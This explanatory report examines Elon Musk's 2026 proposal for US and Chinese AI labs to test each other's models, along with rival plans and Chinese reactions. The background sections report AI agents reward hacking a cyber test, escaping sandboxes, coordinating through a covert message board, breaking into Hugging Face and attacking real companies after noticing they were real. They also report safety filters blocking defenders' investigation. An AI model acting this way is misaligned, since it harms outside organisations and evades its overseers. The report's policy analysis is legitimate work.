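# Elon Musk's call for US and Chinese AI labs to test each other's models

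## What was happening in AI and between the US and China when Musk spoke?

In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, proposed that the leading American and Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) companies test each other's newest models for safety problems before release. Shortly afterward, President Donald Trump hosted the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington. That summer, AI models being tested at American companies had broken into other organizations' computers, and a Chinese company had released a model that came close to the best American ones.

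### The labs and their models

The models are programs that write text and code and, given the right tools, carry out tasks on a computer. Their behavior comes from billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training process, rather than a programmer, gradually adjusts using huge amounts of data. An AI lab is a company or institute that trains its own advanced models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within weeks.

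Most American frontier models are closed. The lab keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send it requests, so it can monitor how people use the model, refuse some requests or withdraw the model. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* says that open weights spread innovation and help people who defend computer systems, but can also put dangerous abilities beyond any company's power to monitor or recall. A safety check before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model, because its maker cannot withdraw it later.

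The main American labs are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Musk's own xAI (Grok), which is now part of SpaceX. Musk was thus proposing rules for a market in which he competes. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported that Grok 4.6 scored about even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely followed index. In China, the best-known labs are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and ByteDance (Doubao). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

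### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI published a full account a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each model had to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to see the most they could do. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct route to the internet. But the models could still reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted internally and that could fetch packages from the internet.

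Artifactory became the escape route, but the problems there began two months before the break-in. On May 12, during a training run, an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task on its own) left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board that OpenAI had never planned. By May 26, agents had worked out how to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. After an alarm on June 27, staff linked odd network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew of and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The next day, the agents had a new route to the internet and a new message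 board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

On July 9 an agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and the application later served as a base for attacks. On July 10 another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On July 11 agents uploaded a doctored dataset that made Hugging Face's servers expose secret keys, then used a second flaw to run their own commands on the servers. They went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers in under 13 hours. By July 13 they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

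The agents did all this to cheat on ExploitGym. Researchers call such behavior reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way the test's designers did not intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Most of the agents already had the right flag, which they could work out from ExploitGym's public code. They kept going because they had read that the grader also checked whether a model had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's internal grader made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but carried on toward its solution.

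Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, an AI model that sorts security signals. On July 16 the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by autonomous agents, though the company did not know whose they were. Its staff tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's.

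On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the incident only as a customer, to ask about its own data. Two days later an alarm went off inside OpenAI, and on July 20 its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack. OpenAI discovered that its models were behind the intrusion a week after it ended.

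The incident did not inspire Musk's idea, since he had already argued for review by competitors in an interview recorded on July 20, the day before OpenAI's announcement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). A review just before release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The harm also resulted from a safety test, so a rival lab running similar tests would need better containment than OpenAI had.

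### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models got out without forcing their way.

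In one case, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued even after its reasoning showed that it had recognized the system as real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

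Anthropic considers the episodes closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The open connection supports that view, but Opus 4.7's persistence counts against it. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed anything. Meta, too, has said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

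### Kimi K3 and the gap between the two countries

On July 16, the day of Hugging Face's disclosure, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by July 27. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website or app that users see.

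American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. As recently as April, the US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems. After K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the lead was gone.

That went too far. Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledges that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 was also clearly behind in the skills that had caused the trouble at Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for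 the strongest American models. On a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, whereas they had to disable the American models' safeguards to measure the same capabilities.

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, in data that run to the end of 2025. In October 2026 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models performed within about 3 percent of their American rivals, compared with 9 percent in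 May. The article also cited a Stanford report that put the difference at 2.7 percent in March, a month before CAISI measured an eight-month lag for DeepSeek. A small difference in test scores can therefore coexist with a lag of many months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

Even if the longer estimates are right, K3 changed the argument about safety. If Chinese labs match an American frontier model within a year and then publish the weights, checks that cover only American labs provide a delay of months.

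### Computing power and export controls

The American advantage in computing power looks larger. For models released in 2025, Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Grok 4 therefore took roughly 33 times as many operations as Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5 roughly 4 times as many. Epoch AI marks all three estimates as speculative, and they measure single training runs, not each country's total stock of chips. Serving customers also takes computing power, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

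US export controls are one reason for the shortage. Labs train and run large models on thousands of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. The controls are meant to slow Chinese AI development by barring sales of the most advanced of these chips to China. A detail in Moonshot's announcement shows their effect. For some tests, the company used Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, instead of the faster H100 that the official setup calls for. But Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips through large smuggling networks, as Axios noted.

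### The leaders' meetings

Musk made his proposal in a year when Trump and Xi had an unusual number of occasions to talk. Trump traveled to Beijing in May. A week before Xi's visit to Washington in September, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) listed AI among the expected topics but described both governments as increasingly skeptical of each other's AI strategy. Washington accused China of extracting abilities from American models, and Beijing accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a slowdown in AI development.

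At the September meeting, the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their leaders met again in November in Shenzhen, where China hosted the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. As of December 5, 2026, the United States was due to host the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, on December 14 and 15 at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami.

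## What exactly did Musk propose?

Musk described the plan in an interview that The Economist published on July 23, 2026, and again by video link on September 14 at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast. In July he proposed an informal arrangement among the leading labs, with governments as a backup. In September he named companies, described the tests and suggested an agreement with China.

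### The July interview

The interviewer, The Economist's editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes, had asked about a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Axios, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded, federally overseen "Frontier AI Standards Body" to test models before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk said he had talked with Hassabis for a few hours before the plan came out and had recommended starting with something quicker.

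The leading labs would hold a call every week or every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Before a lab released a new frontier model, its competitors would have a week or two to test it for harmful effects and recommend fixes. Minton Beddoes asked whether Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would suspect Musk of wanting to steal his ideas. Musk replied that a week of private testing might be enough and that no lab would have to hand over its model, since rivals could test it "via an API or something". An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so the testers would see the model's answers but not its weights.

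Governments would act only if a lab ignored a serious problem. Competitors who judged a new model very dangerous would inform the government, and would ask it to limit the release if the developer did nothing. Musk compared this with the Motion Picture Association, the American film industry body that rates films by their suitability for children. The comparison makes his plan look better than it is, because a panel of parents rates the films, whereas Musk would have rival labs judge each other's models.

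Musk brought up Chinese labs almost in passing. Asked whether he had proposed the idea to anyone, he mentioned Hassabis, said he would probably talk to Anthropic's Dario Amodei too, and added that several Chinese companies were also very good. When Minton Beddoes suggested that safety limits would require both countries to work together, Musk said the reviews should "probably" include Chinese developers of frontier models.

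The Economist's article on the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, says that American and Chinese labs would inspect each other's latest models and report risks to both Washington and Beijing. Musk himself was less specific. He said that either government might act, which could mean that both would be told of every danger or that each would be told only about its own labs. If both were told, a warning about an unreleased American model would show Chinese officials what the model can do, perhaps before anyone had fixed the problem.

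### The September version

At the summit, Musk listed xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). He said that labs currently grade their own homework, and that under his plan "you would at least have competitors grading your homework and raising the alarm". He also argued that several companies running their own tests on the same model would be more likely to find a problem.

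A fuller account appears in *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Cailian on the financial site East Money (东方财富网). Musk explained that every lab has a test harness, a set of tests that check whether a model will help people build biological or nuclear weapons or will deliberately deceive them. He proposed running each model through the other labs' harnesses as well as its developer's own. If the developer left a problem unresolved, competitors could publicly declare the release unsafe, and Musk expected the resulting legal liability to put the developer under enormous pressure. He said the labs could start without waiting for new laws, but the plan would work properly only if China took part.

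The table compares the two versions. Press accounts of the summit are much shorter than the July transcript, so Musk may have repeated some points that reporters left out.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The leading labs, "probably" including Chinese ones | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies |
| Regular contact | A call every week or every few weeks | None reported |
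| Time for testing | One or two weeks before release | Before release; no length reported |
| Purpose of the tests | To find "harmful effects" | To find help with biological or nuclear weapons, or deliberate deception |
| If a lab ignores a warning | Competitors alert a government, which can limit the release | Competitors publicly call the release unsafe, which exposes the lab to liability |
| Role of China | Chinese labs take part | Chinese labs take part, under an agreement with China |

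The method of enforcement changed most. A public warning works faster than an appeal to officials and does not depend on their judgment. But liability depends on courts, and it is hard to say how much weight a Chinese court would give a warning from xAI. China also became more central to the plan. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026), published in Semafor a week before Xi's visit, presented the proposal as a matter between the two countries. An agreement with China would presumably require both governments to take part, so the American labs could begin at once while the Chinese half of the plan waited for diplomats.

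### What he left open

Musk never settled which models would qualify for testing. In July he spoke of a new model "far more intelligent than anything that already exists". Read strictly, that criterion would have exempted Kimi K3, which he ranked below Anthropic's Claude Fable in the same interview. It would also exempt almost every Chinese release as long as Chinese labs trail, even though many are open-weight.

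A looser rule would create a lot of work. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models in the month before the interview appeared. If eight or nine labs took part, seven or eight others would review each model, so four releases in a month would require 28 to 32 reviews, each lasting a week or two. Including only "three or four" Chinese companies, as Musk suggested, would leave out at least one of the country's five best-known labs, and he gave no rule for choosing among them.

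The reviews would take place before a release, so they would miss models that a lab uses only internally. Musk knew that labs hold models back. He said that Anthropic probably had Mythos, the model from which it derived Fable, ready in February, and that it certainly had something much better by July. Under his plan, competitors would have no right to examine such a model until Anthropic decided to release it.

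Musk also did not say what kind of access testers should have. A developer can offer an API with the model's safeguards on or off, show or hide the model's written reasoning, and cap the number of requests. Testers learn how well the public product refuses dangerous requests if the safeguards are on, and what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards if they are off.

Musk also did not say who would settle disputes. If a reviewer called a model dangerous, its developer might reply that it had fixed the problem or that the test was flawed. The plan has no panel to decide between them and no rule on how many competitors must object. A government would have made the final decision under the July version, but in the September version, as reported, the two sides would argue in public and perhaps in court.

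### Why he trusts competitors more than officials

Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release. He told The Economist that competitors have that knowledge and also "an incentive to keep the others honest". The US government was already moving toward reviewing models itself. In June, Trump had signed an executive order asking labs to voluntarily accept oversight of unreleased models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI had briefed the government on GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch.

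Musk's main example was Mythos, which Anthropic had at first declined to release publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws. Minton Beddoes said the US government had threatened to use export controls to prevent a wide release. Musk replied that Amazon, rather than any official, had discovered the danger and had called the White House.

This is weaker support than it first appears. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it was not purely a rival. Musk also complained later in the interview that Amodei had told everyone how terrifying Mythos was. Government testers are more capable than Musk acknowledged, as the detailed British and American measurements of Kimi K3's hacking skills show.

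Labs do have the incentive Musk described, but they also have others. A lab benefits when a competitor's launch is delayed, so it has a reason to exaggerate the problems it finds. It also has a reason to be lenient, because the same competitor will soon review the lab's own model. Musk addressed only the risk that reviewers would keep quiet, saying that they would not be shy.

Personal hostility makes the first problem worse. Musk helped found OpenAI and has fought it in court, so far without success, over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. He promised to put such differences aside ("if we have to talk, we'll talk"), but he spoke warmly of Amodei and said at the summit that Anthropic put more effort into safety than OpenAI did. OpenAI could reasonably doubt that he would review its models fairly.

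### Why he thinks restrictions barely slow China

Musk wants Chinese labs in the plan partly because he expects them to remain competitive whatever the US government does. Some Trump administration officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese models. Musk told The Economist that this would not help, because the United States cannot stop the rest of the world from using those models and a ban would not keep China from taking the lead.

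Musk accepts that American export controls have left China short of chips. Labs outside China, he said, have more chips than they can power, so their limits are electricity and cooling. By his figures, China already produces more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined, and he guesses that it will reach four times the American level. It would therefore have few constraints left once it had enough chips.

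He thinks that day will come sooner than most people realize, because China is close to building its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind and is not allowed to sell them to China, as The Economist explained. So Musk thinks the controls delay China's progress. He did not say by how long, and the warning in late November that Chinese models might fall nine months behind suggests that China is catching up less steadily than he implied.

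Musk told The Economist that data centers in space would relieve the shortage of power outside China. His own company, SpaceX, plans to build them.

### Did he call for a slowdown?

Musk did not join the calls for slower AI development in September, although some coverage could suggest that he did. International Business Times described mutual testing as one of several measures "designed to pace the development of frontier models". Musk had also reposted an essay in which Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier and outside evaluation of models, and had commented that Amodei was right.

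Musk then qualified the comment, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). He said he agreed that AI posed serious risks but was not endorsing Amodei's whole program of slowdown and regulation.

That is consistent with what he had said in July. He saw no way to stop AI, and "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. The reviews he proposed would delay each release by a week or two, or longer if a competitor found something serious. Under the plan, a lab could still train its next model in the meantime.

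### His record and interests

Musk asked for much more than a short review in March 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's latest model. The letter did not define "power", as Fortune (2023) pointed out, and his later plan had the same weakness. The Musk Foundation was the biggest contributor to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, according to Carrier Management (2023). Musk launched xAI less than four months after the letter.

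When Minton Beddoes brought up the letter, Musk played down his part by calling himself one of about 500 signatories. Fortune's headline had put the number at over 1,100, and probably few of the others had such close financial ties to the organizer. Musk said he had changed course because his efforts kept speeding AI up. He had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and then some OpenAI staff had left to found Anthropic. He decided he might as well "join the club", since he could not stop the technology.

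Musk belongs to that club, so he stands to gain from his own proposal. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a former OpenAI board member, called xAI "a complete train wreck" in June and said Musk had described it that way himself. Fortune (2026) reported that all 11 of Musk's original co-founders at xAI had left by May. Hoffman is not neutral, and Grok later scored far better on tests than his comment suggests.

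Even so, a lab trying to catch up learns more from an early look at the leaders' models than the leaders learn from its models. API access would keep the weights secret, but a competitor could still train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. xAI would have to open its models on the same terms. It would also gain regular talks with its rivals, which it lacks today because it does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which several American companies share information about threats.

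Musk has told SpaceX employees that the company's AI revenue could overtake that of all its other businesses as early as September, according to Fortune (2026). That makes it awkward that he mocked OpenAI and Anthropic at the summit for warning of a 10 percent chance that their models would destroy humanity and then asking investors how many shares they wanted.

Anthropic was preparing to go public, but 澎湃新闻 noted that Altman had said OpenAI would not do so in 2026 and had given safety as one reason. SpaceX had listed its shares before the July interview. Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that a year earlier he had put the risk of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Asked whether he still believed that, he said the risk was "not zero" and gave no figure.

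Musk also has business in China, where Tesla runs a factory in Shanghai. On a visit in 2023 he met the foreign, commerce and industry ministers and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. TechCentral reported that he had argued for AI regulation in his meetings there and later said that the Chinese government would seek to introduce it. His interest in involving China therefore predates Kimi K3 by at least three years. Tesla gives him a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, and The Economist found him much less worried about Chinese labs than Amodei is, but any link between the two is a guess.

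xAI could have tried the plan on its own by inviting competitors to test a Grok model before release. Musk made no such offer when The Economist asked what he had done about the idea, and the Chinese reports of his summit appearance do not mention one. By mid-September, two months after saying that the reviews should start immediately, he was still urging the labs to begin.

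## How did other AI leaders and China respond?

Before Musk spoke at the summit, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei had each put forward a plan. Altman described his to Fortune on September 11, and Amodei published an essay the next day. By September 14, Chinese officials and newspapers were criticizing the essay. Most of these statements are therefore rival positions rather than answers to Musk, although his July interview had been public for seven weeks.

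Concern had been growing inside the labs. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that no lab could responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. On September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon publicly announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". According to *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

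### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why investing in safety research is no longer enough. One, he writes, is that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If left unchecked, this process could outrun labs' ability to understand and control what they build.

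Amodei's other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thinks that was only because the agents weren't capable of more. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he gives no calculation to support this. He wants every frontier lab to act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledges that Anthropic has had milder ones.

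Amodei thinks the pause that Musk and others demanded in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if labs spent it on alignment (making models reliably do what their developers intend).

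Labs would go on training models under his plan, which has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.
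3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

### Can he restrict China's chips and still ask for its help?

In Amodei's plan, American labs can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones. If they slow down more, he writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He expects that those projects would then run risks that American labs are avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

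Amodei therefore wants the American lead to grow. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. He also wants better security at American labs and action against unauthorized distillation. He expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, the period in which he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically, according to a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). His company, Anthropic, takes the same position in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and warns against squandering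 the American advantage in it.

Yet Amodei also writes that slowing AI down worldwide will require cooperation from China, by far the most advanced of the autocracies. Epoch AI put the average American lead at seven months. By a rough calculation, American labs would gain seven months by using up that whole lead, and would end up level with China. Amodei hopes for a year or two, so the rest has to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too, which is why he asks for both.

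The two aims are harder to combine in a negotiation, because the United States would be asking China to hold back its labs while openly working to keep them behind. The obvious concession would be looser chip controls, but Amodei wants to tighten them. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

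Amodei's wording may also make cooperation harder. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after labels such as "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, but concedes that the study did not cover political leaders.

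Amodei told CBS News on September 13 that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). In effect, he proposes relying on measures that do not need China's consent and seeking agreement where US and Chinese interests plainly overlap. In the same interview, he said the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. His position had changed little by December. In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted it would last and still listed chip controls among the alternatives.

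That answer works for a narrow agreement. The two countries could ban AI-made biological weapons and keep competing over chips, because neither would lose its place in the race by signing. A shared slowdown is different, because the country that is behind would give up some of its chance to catch up. Musk's peer review is closer to a narrow agreement, since a delay of a week or two per release would hardly change who is ahead.

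### What Altman asked of Trump and Xi

Altman told Fortune that an AI agreement between the two presidents "should be easy to agree to" and would earn them a shared Nobel Peace Prize. Trump has often said he deserves the prize, which may explain why Altman mentioned it.

Altman wanted the two leaders to accept that neither country should take more than a certain level of risk in developing AI. They would set shared rules on development, testing and monitoring that labs would have to meet before going further. Both countries, or an international body, would then oversee compliance. Altman thought the pact could fit on one page. He said a ban on recursive self-improvement alone would probably not be enough.

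Ma also quotes him as saying that each country fears the other will reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first and gain a large advantage in power. He argues that neither should risk losing control of AI to win that race, so the oversight would have to catch rule-breakers and also prevent one country from "running away" with the technology.

On this point Altman sounds more accommodating than Amodei, who wants the American lead to widen. But ABC News noted that OpenAI has also called protecting that lead a national security imperative, so Altman's aims conflict in much the same way as Amodei's. He also underestimates the difficulty. One page is enough to state a principle, but the two governments would still have to agree on which tests count, what result stops a project and what inspectors may see.

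Altman's plan differs from Musk's mainly in who does the checking. Altman would start with the US and Chinese presidents and give oversight to governments or an international body, whereas Musk would start with the labs and have them test each other. The plans are compatible, since a pact between the two countries could use rival labs as testers.

### What Chinese officials and state media said

The Foreign Ministry gave the mildest official response. At a press conference on September 14, a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about "Elon Musk and others", who had called for slower development and said that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American security. The second view was Amodei's, so the question blurred the two men's positions. Guo said that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that all sides should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that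 spreading threat narratives and engaging in confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

In Cailian's report of his reply, Guo does not criticize Musk by name or reject joint testing. Cailian published the report at 4:09 p.m. in Beijing, just after 1 a.m. in Los Angeles, so Guo spoke before Musk appeared at the summit that day and cannot have been answering the September version of the proposal. He also had reason to be careful, because the two governments were planning talks on the risks of frontier AI that month.

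The state-run tabloid Global Times was much harsher. Its editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global governance. Beijing Daily carried a separate commentary on September 13 that also named Musk and Altman as Americans who had quickly backed Amodei, although Musk later qualified his support.

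Global Times carried a more careful argument in its news report. Xiang Ligang, a telecom and technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that a worldwide slowdown needs China while trying to hold China back. This describes the tension fairly but leaves out Amodei's reason for wanting a lead. The editorial also warned that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI. That warning accepts the danger that worries Amodei and, taken at face value, supports including Chinese labs in safety work.

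Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, made friendlier remarks on September 15 at the Xiangshan Forum, an annual security conference in Beijing. He said the two countries should "go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing, but left open how to balance cooperation with their rivalry. As a former ambassador, Cui could speak more freely than Guo, so his remarks show that the idea was acceptable in Beijing, but not that the government had adopted it.

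The current ambassador, Xie Feng, said something similar two weeks later, after Xi's visit. He told Newsweek on September 29 that the two countries had a special responsibility to install "guardrails and brakes" together instead of engaging in an arms race, according to China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026). But he also said experience had proved that open source does not create insecurity. That view would be a problem for peer review, which matters most for open-weight models.

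### What people at Chinese labs said

The best-known reaction from inside a Chinese lab came from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. On September 13, after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model, he wrote on his personal blog that society might be heading toward either communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city dominated by corporations. He wanted frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone and did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

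Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that the post went viral, received sympathetic coverage in major Chinese media and drew overwhelmingly supportive comments. By September 18 DeepSeek had neither backed Liu nor asked him to take the post down, so the post is not a company position. It suggests, however, that some of the engineers who would examine Claude under Musk's plan would start out deeply suspicious of Anthropic.

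Liu keeps working for much the same reason that Musk gave for joining the industry. Liu expects AI to match him within six months to a year at his specialty, writing the low-level programs that make models run efficiently on chips. He argues that other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped or sabotaged the work, so he sees no choice but to join the race.

### Do these calls serve the leading labs?

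The charge of self-interest predates the September essay. In June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous releases and should require certain safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

In September, critics repeated both accusations. Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and co-host of the podcast behind the All-In Summit, wrote that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese open models, and that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies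 could profit from fear. Once people believe that AI will decide the future of civilization, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises barriers to competitors and increases its valuation. A higher valuation would help Anthropic as it prepared to go public.

Shultz welcomes the plan's outside evaluators but regards distillation as a commercial problem that Amodei presents as a national security threat. He also rejects the claim that American labs are carefully preventing risks that Chinese labs would run, noting that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behavior by its models.

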